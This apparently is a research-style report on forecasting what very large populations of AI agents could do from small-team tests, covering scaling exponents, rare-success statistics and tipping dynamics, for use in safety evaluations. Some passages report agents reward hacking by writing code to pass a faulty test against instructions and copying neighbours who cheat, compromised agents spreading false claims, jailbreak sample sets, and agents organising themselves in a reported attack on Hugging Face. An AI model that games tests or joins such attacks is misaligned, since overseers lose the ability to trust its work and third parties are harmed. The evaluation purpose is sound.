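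The tree also doesn't describe who talked to whom in *Avalon-M1*. If all eight specialists had reported directly to the lead, the lead would have needed 130% of its time. Specialists spent at most 3.1% of their working time coordinating with the lead at any team size. By the end of training, they spent about 6% of their working time coordinating with each other in teams of up to two and about 12% in teams of five to eight. The formula therefore fits the total up to nine agents but doesn't explain it, which weakens the case for extending it to 1,000.

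A developer could instead assume that every doubling adds as much coordination as the step from four hires to eight. That step added 3.7 percentage points on the training tasks and about 6 points on six separate benchmarks, where the share rose from 28% to 34%. At 1,000 agents, coordination would then take 56% of working time based on the training tasks, or 76% based on the benchmarks. With the tree included, the estimates of time left for other work differ by almost a factor of three, from 24% to 68%.

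Coordination time accounts for only part of the loss. If all agents were equally busy, time spent on work other than coordination grew about 3.6-fold between one specialist and eight, while code output, which scaled with an exponent of 0.41, grew only 2.3-fold. Duplicated work or a large fixed contribution from the lead could explain the rest. Some coordination is also useful, since large teams did best when it took 15–20% of their time and did worse than average when it took almost none.

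### The economists' λ

Economists often represent the combined losses with one exponent, λ. The economist Charles Jones used it in a 1995 model of growth in which

new ideas per year = θ × L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how much easier or harder existing ideas make it to find new ones. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they find per year. If λ = 0.5, they find only 41% more, because they duplicate some of each other's work.

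λ is hard to measure for people because the number of researchers and the stock of ideas have grown together over the past century. When each researcher produces less, economists can attribute the decline either to crowding or to new ideas becoming harder to find.

Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative applied λ to agents in 2026. He estimated it at between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Understanding AI, and said this agrees well with economists' estimates for human teams. The table shows how many perfectly parallel agents would do as much work in the same time.

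| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 4 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 |

A population of 10,000 agents would thus finish the work about 100 to 630 times as fast as one agent, but the operator would pay for about 16 to 100 times as many agent-hours.

How much to trust those figures depends on the team sizes behind the estimate, which Understanding AI does not give. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), compares one, four and 16 agents at web research and at finding security flaws, although Ord may have used other data. If his largest team had 16 agents, the extrapolation ratio for a claim about 10,000 agents would be 625.

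Small errors in timing would then change the forecast a great deal. An evaluator can estimate λ by comparing how long different teams take to reach the same score. If four agents are twice as fast as one, λ = ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. If they are 2.2 times as fast, λ is 0.57, and the forecast for 10,000 agents rises from 100 to almost 190. OpenAI estimated its running times by simulation and based those for teams on the lead agent alone, so errors of 10% would not be surprising in such data.

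OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem took about 10,000 agents 88 hours. Ord's range for λ, 0.5 to 0.7, implies that 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that the company had not tried because such runs are so expensive. Until someone runs such a comparison, any value of λ for thousands of agents is a guess based on smaller teams.

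λ describes how quickly a group gets through work, and the ability to solve harder problems may grow more slowly. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that the clearest evidence from larger agent teams points to logarithmic or weaker gains on hard problems. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling adds the same amount instead of multiplying the total. If the first doubling adds 41%, as it does with λ = 0.5, then 10,000 agents achieve only 6.5 times as much as one, instead of 100 times.

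Models of AI research have assumed a much higher λ. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so λ = 1. According to Naam, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6-fold, which corresponds to λ of about 1.4. These models concern research output, whereas Naam's evidence concerns success on problems, so both could be right. A developer who takes an exponent from this literature has to check whether the inability claim depends on research output or on success on problems.

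### Outputs that grow faster than population

Cities provide data at much larger scales than teams do. In 2007, Luís Bettencourt and colleagues fitted power laws to the relation between a city's population and quantities such as roads, wages and patents. Infrastructure tended to grow more slowly than population, while wealth and invention grew faster. *Avalon-M1* lists several of their exponents beside results for human teams and firms:

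| Quantity | Exponent | Change when size doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Force on a rope, by group size | 0.65 | +57% |
| Net income of US listed firms, by sales | 0.77 | +71% |
| Road surface in German cities, by population | 0.83 | +78% |
| Housing in US cities, by population | 1.00 | +100% |
| Wages in US cities, by population | 1.12 | +117% |
| New patents in US cities, by population | 1.27 | +141% |
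| Open-source activity, by number of developers | 1.33 | +151% |

An exponent above 1 would be alarming for an inability claim, because output per agent would rise as the population grew. If agents' discoveries increased with population as patents do in cities, 10,000 agents would make about 8,600 times as many discoveries as 8 agents, with only 1,250 times as many agents.

But the residents of a city, unlike the members of a team, work on thousands of separate projects, and successful cities attract inventive people from elsewhere. Comparing large and small cities therefore doesn't show what would happen if a small city gained average residents. Even the finding about open-source software is in dispute, because a later study of 58 projects found that output per developer falls as teams grow.

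The *Avalon-M1* organisations resembled cities in their communication but not in their output. Reads of the shared archive grew as N^1.13, close to the exponent for wages in cities, while the code they wrote grew more slowly than the number of specialists. These fits cover only one to eight specialists, while studies of cities cover populations that differ by several orders of magnitude. A very large population working on many separate projects could behave more like a city than like one of these teams. The urban exponents are therefore a reason not to assume that returns must always diminish.

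### How copies of a model differ from people

Copies of one model share more of their errors than people with different backgrounds do. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* measured the correlation between answers from copies of Qwen2.5-7B before any discussion. On difficult multiple-choice questions it was about 0.97, so any number of copies supplied about as much variety as one. On arithmetic problems it was 0.51, and it rose to 0.78 after the copies read one another's answers. Of the changes tested, only mixing different models removed this limit on variety. Because of shared errors, adding copies improves results less than adding people would. The effect should be largest when success depends on one unusual idea, and smaller when agents divide up routine work.

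Copies don't have to be recruited, which makes the curve steeper. An operator can start 10,000 of them at once, and a new copy can read an existing agent's notes without interrupting it. This removes much of the delay behind Brooks's law. The advantage is greatest under a short deadline, when a human organisation would still be hiring. Some delay remains because new agents have to read about the project and the lead has to plan their work.

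Agents can also read one another's full records, whereas people depend on what their colleagues remember to write down. This should reduce duplicated work and make the curve steeper in small teams. It helps less in a large population because there is much more to read. Anthropic's 1,000 agents produced about 2 billion tokens in their work on Fermat's Last Theorem, so an agent that read everything would have read about 1,000 times as much as it wrote. Reading one another's records can also flatten the curve if it leads agents to copy one approach too early.

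Whether agents loaf seems to depend on their training and incentives. Copies don't get tired, and the shared reward in *Avalon-M1* gave each agent as much for a teammate's progress as for its own. During training, the share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to almost 60%. But in a separate game, where agents chose how much to give to a common fund, average contributions peaked at 81% of what the agents had, fell to 31%, then recovered to just over 50%. When the agents could punish one another, contributions stayed at 94–97%. If agents loaf less than people, the curve will be steeper, but an evaluator should check the logs to see whether they do.

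Human organisations also had to discover by trial and error how to manage large groups. The management researcher Ethan Mollick expected that people would need to design agent teams with similar care. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he writes that he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work too. If so, the curve may become steeper with each generation of models, while the human exponents stay the same. Ord's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol could then be too low for its successors, even if it is right for that model.

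### Testing a fitted curve against the human range

Because these differences work in both directions and nobody has measured their size among thousands of agents, a human exponent can't replace one measured on agents. It can still give the developer a range to test their own curve against.

Suppose tests with up to 8 agents give a scaling exponent of 0.3, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.4, and that harm becomes possible at 20 times the output of 8 agents. At an exponent of 0.4, 10,000 agents would produce 17 times as much as 8, so the inability claim appears to hold. At exponents of 0.5 to 0.7, Ord's range, they would produce 35 to 147 times as much, and the claim would fail.

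The developer then has to explain why its agents gain less from larger teams than people usually do. The proxy task may divide poorly, the harness may limit the larger teams, or the copies may share too many errors. A test with 64 agents would help settle whether the low exponent is real. The 64 agents should produce 1.9 times as much as 8 agents if the exponent is 0.3, 2.8 times as much if it is 0.5, and 4.3 times as much if it is 0.7. Even a few runs could distinguish the lowest of these results from the highest.

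Suppose the tests give an exponent of 0.9, which implies that 10,000 agents would produce about 610 times as much as 8. The developer shouldn't reduce that forecast to 147 times just because human teams rarely scale that well. Agents need no recruitment and may loaf less, so they could scale better than people. In an inability claim, human evidence may therefore raise the upper end of a forecast but should not lower it.

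The human range should also come from work that resembles the dangerous task. For a single attack program whose parts must fit together, an exponent λ between 0.5 and 0.7 is a reasonable comparison. For thousands of separate attacks on different targets, the developer should test the claim against a λ of at least 1.

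## Abilities that appear only in large groups

Small teams can score zero at every size an evaluator tests, even when a large population would succeed. Each attempt may be so unlikely to succeed that only a large population makes enough of them. The job may need more labour than a small team can supply before the deadline. The agents may also influence one another differently once the group passes a certain size. A smooth curve fitted to zeros would miss all three possibilities, so evaluators need other measurements to detect them.

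### Rare success

Suppose again that each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of succeeding. An evaluator who runs 400 independent attempts will probably see no success, because the chance that they all fail is 0.999^400, or 0.67. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a population that makes 10,000 attempts has a 99.995% chance of succeeding at least once, even if its agents are no more skilled than the ones tested and don't work together.

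| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that 400 attempts all fail | Chance that 10,000 attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.8% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.6% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.96% | 1.0% |

Four hundred failures are strong evidence against a success rate of 1 in 100. But they are about as likely at a rate of 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in a million, and the population's chance of success is more than sixty times higher at the first of those rates than at the second.

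When success is rare, the number of attempts matters more than team size. Going from 400 solo runs to 10,000 is a 25-fold increase, compared with a 1,250-fold increase from teams of 8 to a team of 10,000. Solo runs are therefore an inexpensive way to study rare success, but they provide no evidence about teamwork.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. The first assumption fails when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an evaluator makes one attempt at each of 400 tasks. The chance of seeing no success is 67% if every task has a success rate of 1 in 1,000, and also 67% if one task in 100 has a success rate of 10% and the rest are impossible. Yet 10,000 attempts at each task would solve almost all the tasks in the first case and only 1% of them in the second.

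Real benchmarks usually fall somewhere between these cases. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training). On each task, the chance that every attempt would fail fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the tasks, it usually fell only as a power law, k^(−b) for k attempts, because a few tasks had success rates close to zero. With b = 0.3, making 100 times as many attempts would still leave about a quarter of the unsolved tasks unsolved. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of very hard tasks, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

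Agents may also learn from earlier failures. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formula covers only fresh attempts, not methods such as repairing code in response to test results. Agents with a shared record can work that way, so the formula may underestimate what they can do. In the video game LP85, for instance, solo agents failed all 64 attempts, but most teams of five finished.

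The population must also be able to recognise a success. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept growing as the number of attempts increased by four orders of magnitude. On a set of software repairs, where tests can check the answer, one model's share rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Without an automatic check, common ways of choosing an answer, such as voting, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

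An imperfect check may be enough, depending on how many candidates the attacker can try. Suppose 10,000 attempts contain 10 real successes, and a checker accepts all 10 but also accepts 1% of the failures. This leaves the attacker with about 110 candidates. An attacker who can try them all will succeed, while one who gets only one try has a 9% chance.

### Forecasting rare outcomes from small samples

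Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast behaviour that does not appear in a small test. They studied queries to a model rather than teams of agents. Each query has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows a certain behaviour, such as giving dangerous information. A larger set of queries will usually contain some with higher elicitation probabilities, and the method predicts how high they will be:

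1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. For a deployment with n queries, extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Along this line, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third two more times, the top 0.001% will have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 60. Researchers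 could therefore use a test of 1,000 queries to predict a serious weakness that would show up only among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

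The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The researchers also used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful output among up to 500,000 queries. The average error for those forecasts was 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of 20.

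These forecasts assume that the queries in deployment resemble those in the test, which may not be true if attackers adapt. The method is also harder to use for long projects. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specific short output directly from the model. Nobody can do that for a team's two-day project, so an evaluator would have to estimate p by running the project many times.

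Kazdan and colleagues studied repeated attempts, which are closer to a population of agents working separately. They had records of 10,000 attempts at each problem in several programming, mathematics and jailbreak sets. From an average of 1 to 100 attempts per problem, they predicted the share of problems a model would solve within 10 to 1,000 attempts. Power laws fitted by ordinary regression often predicted success rates above 100%. Predictions from Schaeffer and colleagues' method were consistently too low for large numbers of attempts.

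Their own method fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves, to the problems' success rates. It also directs more attempts to the problems with the fewest successes, because these most affect results at large scale. In one simulation with 64 problems and a total of 256 attempts, spread evenly for both methods, the typical error in the predicted success rate at 1,000 attempts was about 0.4 percentage points with the new fit and 17 with the older one. The simulation favoured the new method by drawing the problems' success rates from a beta distribution.

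Neither approach can forecast much from failures alone. If no attempt at any problem succeeds, the best-fitting beta distribution puts all its weight at zero, and the forecast is zero for any number of attempts. Kazdan and colleagues also show that with too few attempts, an evaluator cannot tell impossible problems from very hard ones. They could not measure success rates below 1 in 10,000 with their data, though a population of 10,000 agents would still often succeed at rates just below that.

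An evaluator can get around some of this by measuring intermediate steps. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated the chance that a model produces extremely long or repetitive output. They started with prompts that produced moderately long outputs, searched similar prompts for longer outputs, and repeated the search from there. They multiplied the larger probabilities at each step to get the small final probability, which they could estimate with as few as 200 evaluations.

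Suppose a task has three stages, and an agent that reaches a stage completes it 10% of the time. The chance of completing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who makes 1,200 full attempts expects 1.2 successes and has a 30% chance of seeing none. The evaluator can instead save the agents' files and memory at the end of each stage, then make 400 attempts at each stage, starting the second and third stages from the saved points. That gives about 40 successes per stage and an estimate of the overall chance to within about 26%. The error will be larger if attempts from the same saved point aren't independent.

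Other recent methods also direct effort towards promising partial results. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly move the sampling budget to partly written outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event. This was more efficient than sampling complete outputs and didn't require training another model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a method that produces fewer estimates of exactly zero. It also proposes scoring forecasts with different penalties for underestimates and overestimates, which suits inability claims because an underestimate is the more dangerous error.

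### A minimum workforce

Some jobs are too big for a small team to finish on time, even if every agent has the necessary skills. A job that takes 20,000 agent-hours and is due in 48 hours needs at least 417 agents (20,000 / 48 = 416.7), so any smaller team will fail. An evaluator who records only whether a team finishes would give zero to teams of 1, 8, 64 and 400. Repeating the trials can reveal successes that are rare, but it would not change these scores or show that the teams were too small.

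The minimum of 417 assumes the agents divide the work perfectly. It rises if they duplicate work or spend time coordinating. With the economists' exponent λ, N agents do as much work as N^λ perfectly parallel ones, so the minimum is 416.7^(1/λ). The table shows how much of the job each team would complete in 48 hours at λ = 1 and at both ends of Ord's range.

| Agents | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 |
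|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 15% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| 417 | 100% | 16% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Minimum to finish | 417 | about 5,500 | about 174,000 |

Whether 10,000 agents could do the job depends on λ, which can be estimated from the share of the job that small teams complete but not from their pass/fail scores. Depending on λ, a team of 64 would complete 15%, 4.4% or 1.9% of the job, and those results are easy to tell apart.

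Giving a small team more time can also show that it lacks only labour. Understanding AI describes a test from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 in which a team of 100 agents was far ahead of teams of 10 and 30 after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. An evaluator who stopped the test at two hours and set the pass mark between those scores would have concluded that only the team of 100 had the ability.

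Extra time doesn't help when a task requires many things to happen at once. Suppose the task is to keep 50 machines running, and each needs one agent's constant attention. A team of 49 will fail however much time it has. But the number of machines kept running would still rise steadily with team size, so measuring it in smaller teams would show where the threshold lies.

### Partial credit and the debate over emergent abilities

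AI researchers have had a similar debate about model size. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller language models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how researchers scored the answers. If a model scores nothing unless every part of a long answer is right, steady improvement on the parts can look like a sudden gain in ability.

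The same thing can happen with team size. Suppose a project has ten components that must all work, and a team's chance of getting each one right rises by 5 percentage points with every doubling. If the components are independent, the chance that all ten work is the chance for one component raised to the tenth power:

| Agents | Chance that one component works | Chance that all ten work |
|---|---|---|
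| 8 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 512 | 80% | 11% |
| 4,096 | 95% | 60% |

An evaluator who ran 100 projects with teams of 8 would have a 90% chance of seeing no complete success. The score for single components would be 50%, well within measurable range, and its growth with team size would give early warning.

The jump can still be dangerous even if it is an artefact. If an attack program works only when all ten components work, the all-or-nothing score measures what matters to the attacker. Partial credit makes the jump easier to predict, but the attack's chance of working still rises from almost zero to 60%.

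Some jumps remain even with a better metric. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, language models performed no better than guessing until their training loss (a measure of prediction error) fell below a certain level, even when the researchers used continuous scores. Teams may show similar jumps, but these results come from training single models.

Evaluators should therefore use partial credit to forecast performance and an all-or-nothing score to decide whether the forecast level would be harmful. They should choose which parts of a task earn credit before seeing the results, and weight those parts by how much they contribute to success. Otherwise partial credit can exaggerate the danger. For example, a team might complete 95% of a project quickly and then stop because none of its agents can do the remaining 5%.

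### Group dynamics that tip

A group's behavior can also change as the group grows. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simple game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each round, two agents each choose one of two words, gaining points if they match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and knows nothing about the rest of the population. After many rounds, the whole population usually settles on one word.

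In small groups, early luck strongly influences which word the group settles on. As groups grow, luck averages out and small tendencies in the model determine the outcome. In one GPT-4o experiment with four increasing population sizes, the share of runs that settled on the same word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. Flint and colleagues call the population size at which the outcome becomes certain a threshold. Across four models and eleven word pairs, it ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000.

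For one word pair, a single Llama agent preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. An evaluator who tested teams of one, two and four would have predicted the wrong outcome for a large population.

Flint and colleagues simulated the larger populations. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities in place of live agents. The simulations closely matched direct runs with the models. But choosing between two words is much simpler than working on a software project, so the thresholds themselves don't apply to other tasks.

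False claims can show a different kind of threshold. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, had agents answer factual questions over five rounds while reading one another's answers. He borrowed the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. Here it measures how many further adoptions each unsupported claim leads to. If it is below 1, false claims die out, and if it is above 1, they spread. With some agents or the fact-checker compromised, and no defence against false claims, the results were:

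| Agents | Reproduction number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 83.6% |
| 6 | 1.08 | 81.2% |
| 9 | 1.19 | 78.9% |
| 12 | 1.31 | 76.8% |

The reproduction number for false claims rises above 1 somewhere between three and six agents. After ten steps of spreading, 100 false claims would become about 31 at a reproduction number of 0.89 and about 1,500 at 1.31, as long as enough agents remain to adopt them.

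Factors other than team size also affect this threshold. With six agents, the reproduction number was 0.78 after one round and 1.32 after ten, so a short test could miss the problem even with a large enough team. The number also varied by model, with 0.92 for six copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1.22 for six copies of GPT-5.3. It was far below 1 without an attack, and it stayed below 1 even for 12 agents when a defence checked claims and isolated unreliable agents.

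The largest of these experiments with live agents studied cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and told them not to write code specifically to pass it. There were 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and every agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

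This is evidence that cheating spreads through exposure. It doesn't show that cheating begins at a certain size, because Vaid did not vary the size of these networks. In a separate experiment without earlier work to copy, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

Size could still matter indirectly, because a large population is more likely to contain an agent that cheats without having seen another do it. If one agent in 1,000 does this, a team of 8 has a 0.8% chance of containing one, while a population of 10,000 will contain about ten. Each of them could then lead others to cheat.

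### What tipping means for capability

These three experiments measure agents' behaviour (which word they choose, which claims they believe and whether they follow a rule), and none shows a large group gaining an ability that a small one lacked. Vaid's agents could already write the forbidden code when working alone, and 7% of them did. According to Understanding AI, hundreds of OpenAI agents organised themselves into teams without prompting during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That account does not compare them with a smaller group, so it is not evidence that this ability requires a large group either.

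If small teams stop when the only way forward breaks a rule, an evaluator may mistake their restraint for inability. A larger group might finish the same task if one agent breaks the rule and others copy it. A claim that small teams can't do a task has to hold for teams that are trying to succeed, so the evaluator should find out why each team stopped.

Sharing a useful discovery can also make a group more capable. Suppose a task has two steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds one time in 1,000. Each agent gets one attempt at the first step and, if it has a solution to the first, one attempt at the second. If 10,000 agents work separately, the chance that at least one completes both steps is 1%. If they share the first solution, all 10,000 can attempt the second step, and the chance of completing the task rises to 99.99%. A team of 8 that shares its results has only a 0.006% chance, so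 a test of that size would show almost no benefit from sharing, despite its large effect at population scale.

Crossing a size threshold can also lower performance. Accuracy in Jamshidi's experiment fell as teams grew. Flint and colleagues found that, for two word pairs, large Llama populations often failed to agree on a word. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, a single team's score rose and then fell as the team grew. Adding agents to a majority vote can help or hurt. If each agent independently picks the right plan 52% of the time, a group of 9 chooses it 55% of the time, and a group of 10,001 almost always does. At 48%, the large group almost always chooses the wrong plan. A claim that a large group can't do something shouldn't rely on such a drop, just as it shouldn't rely on the falling part of a fitted curve.

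### Warning signs in small tests

A small test can look for several signs that a larger group might succeed:

- Some runs get much further than others. If most runs fail at the first stage but a few reach the last, complete success may be rare rather than impossible. The evaluator should report the furthest stage reached as well as the average.
- Teams run out of time while still making progress, so they may lack only labour.
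- Partial credit rises with team size while complete success stays at zero. In the job of 20,000 agent-hours, this would be visible with 8 and 64 agents.
- Repeated runs become more alike as teams grow. If 60% of pairs, 70% of teams of eight and 85% of teams of 32 settle on the same plan, a large population may always choose it, so the evaluator should check how well that plan works.
- One agent's idea reaches many others. The evaluator can plant a correct hint in some runs and a false claim in others, then count how many agents adopt each. An average of nearly one further adoption per agent suggests that the idea might spread widely in a larger or longer run.

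The evaluator can also give a small team a rare discovery that a task depends on and see whether the team can do the rest. If one agent in 10,000 might make the discovery, a small team will almost never make it unaided. If the team succeeds with this help, the inability claim depends entirely on how hard the discovery is to make. If it still fails, the developer has evidence of a second obstacle.

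Finding no warning signs is weaker evidence than finding some. If the true success rate is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator who runs 400 attempts has a 96% chance of seeing no successes. Measuring by stages helps only if some attempts get past the first stage. A trend across teams of 1 to 32 agents also cannot rule out a change at 5,000, especially if the change depends on how long the agents interact.

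Small teams may also never try the strategy that a large population would use. With 10,000 agents, it may be worth assigning 1,000 to explore unlikely approaches, 500 to build tools for the others and 100 to check everyone's results. A team of 8 is too small to divide its work this way, and the early stages of such a plan might earn no marks on a partial-credit scale based on how a team of 8 works.

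## Checking the curve with larger runs

The most useful check on a fitted curve is to write down a prediction of how a larger team will perform, then run that team. Refitting the curve without the largest team is a weaker check, because an evaluator who has already seen that team's result can keep trying formulas until one reproduces it.

Results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 show how much one larger run could settle. On a benchmark called ProgramBench, agents receive a compiled program and its documentation and have to write a working copy from scratch. Anthropic used 166 programs and graded the copies at intervals during each run. A team of three reached an average score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as a single agent. Two formulas reproduce that figure exactly. One is a power law with an exponent of ln 1.8 / ln 3 = 0.535. The other is Amdahl's law with two-thirds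 of the work divisible, since 1 / (1/3 + (2/3)/3) = 1.8. For larger teams they predict these speedups:

| Agents | Power law | Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 12 | 2.9 |
| 300 | 21 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 138 | 3.0 |

The formulas' predictions differ by a factor of 46 at 10,000 agents, but a few runs with 10 agents could show that at least one formula is wrong. The next team tested therefore only has to be large enough that the remaining formulas' predictions differ by more than the results vary from run to run, even if that size is well short of population scale.

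### What to write down

The prediction should specify the tasks, each agent's budget, the number of runs and the scoring metric. For each formula still in use, it should give a central value and an interval, such as a 90% prediction interval. The interval must account for both chance variation in the new runs and uncertainty about the curve. If results have a standard deviation of 30% between runs, the average of four runs has a standard error of 15%, so even a perfect curve would often miss by 10% or more.

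An inability claim is about a team's best performance, so an evaluator can legitimately improve the harness for 100 agents. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting it can stop when the score matches the prediction. One solution is to improve the harness on one set of tasks, freeze it, and then predict the score on a second set that no 100-agent team has attempted.

Evaluators also have to define time, because hundreds of agents running at once can slow down the servers. Anthropic and *Avalon-M1* both report derived latency instead of clock time. Anthropic divides each agent's input and output tokens by fixed processing speeds and adds the time its tools took. This makes harnesses easier to compare, but it leaves out the delays from busy servers that an attacker with a real deadline would also face. An evaluator testing a 72-hour limit should record both derived latency and clock time.

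### From 3 agents to 300

A practical sequence is 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 agents. After the runs with 10 agents, the evaluator fits the curve and predicts the result for 30, then refits and predicts the result for 100, and so on. Each step roughly triples the team, which is enough to expose many bad formulas without paying for a very large run right away.

These steps are much shorter than the final extrapolation, which goes from 300 agents to 10,000, a factor of 33. Errors too small to notice at each step can add up over that range. The evaluator should therefore also predict the 300-agent result directly from the runs with up to 10 agents, a factor of 30. If the curve underestimates growth by 10% at every step, each short prediction may look acceptable, but the long one will be 25% below the result.

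The acceptable error depends on the margin of safety. Suppose that tests with up to 30 agents predict that 10,000 would produce a quarter of the output needed to cause harm. On a log scale, going from 30 agents to 10,000 is equivalent to 4.8 steps of the size from 30 to 100. If output grew by a third more than predicted at every step, the forecast would be too low by a factor of 1.33^4.8, or about 4, which would eliminate the margin. The evaluator could instead set the limit for the 100-agent test at 15% above the prediction, which would correspond to an error of about a factor of 2 at 10,000 agents. If results vary by 30% between runs, it takes about 16 runs to reduce the standard error to 7.5%, half of that limit.

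The evaluator can write down the following rules before the first prediction:

- If the result is within the limits, keep the formula, add the new data and predict the next size.
- If the result is too high, return to the choice of curve. Re-estimating the exponent isn't enough, because almost any formula can fit one more point after the fact. The developer should withdraw the inability claim until a new formula has predicted a further size correctly.
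- If the result is too low, look for a fault in the harness first, such as the shared machine that disrupted Anthropic's 100-agent runs. Splitting the agents into separate teams may also recover the lost performance. The evaluator should lower the curve only if the shortfall remains.
- If three results in a row are within the limits but on the same side of the prediction, widen the next interval. Chance alone produces such a run one time in four, so it isn't enough to reject the formula.
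- If two successive replacement formulas also fail, stop extrapolating and limit the claim to the sizes tested.

### Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of up to 100

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers a similar range of sizes, with single agents and teams of 10, 30 and 100. According to Understanding AI, most of the gain came between 1 agent and 10, and gains beyond that were much smaller. The team of 100 was ahead after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

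A curve that adds the same number of points for every doubling of agents would not have predicted this pattern. Going from 10 agents to 100 takes as many doublings as going from 1 to 10, so a curve of this kind fitted to the results at 1 and 10 agents would predict the same gain again at 100.

Including the 30-agent result would help, but only if the evaluator considered a curve that levels off. Suppose teams of 1, 10 and 30 agents scored 40, 60 and 64. A straight line fitted against the logarithm of team size predicts 74 for a team of 100. A curve that approaches a ceiling, of the form C − D × N^(−s), fits the three scores exactly and predicts about 66.5. The three scores don't clearly rule out the line, which comes within 2.5 points of each, but one good measurement at 100 agents would show which prediction is closer.

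The evaluator would also need a separate prediction for each deadline. A curve that correctly predicted a small final gain from 30 agents to 100 would have badly mispredicted the two-hour scores. The final scores could support a developer's claim about an attacker with plenty of time, but not a claim about an attacker with two hours.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run in September 2026 was much larger. The agents proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the proof to a single group of about 10,000 agents and reports 2.7 million messages and 130 billion output tokens.

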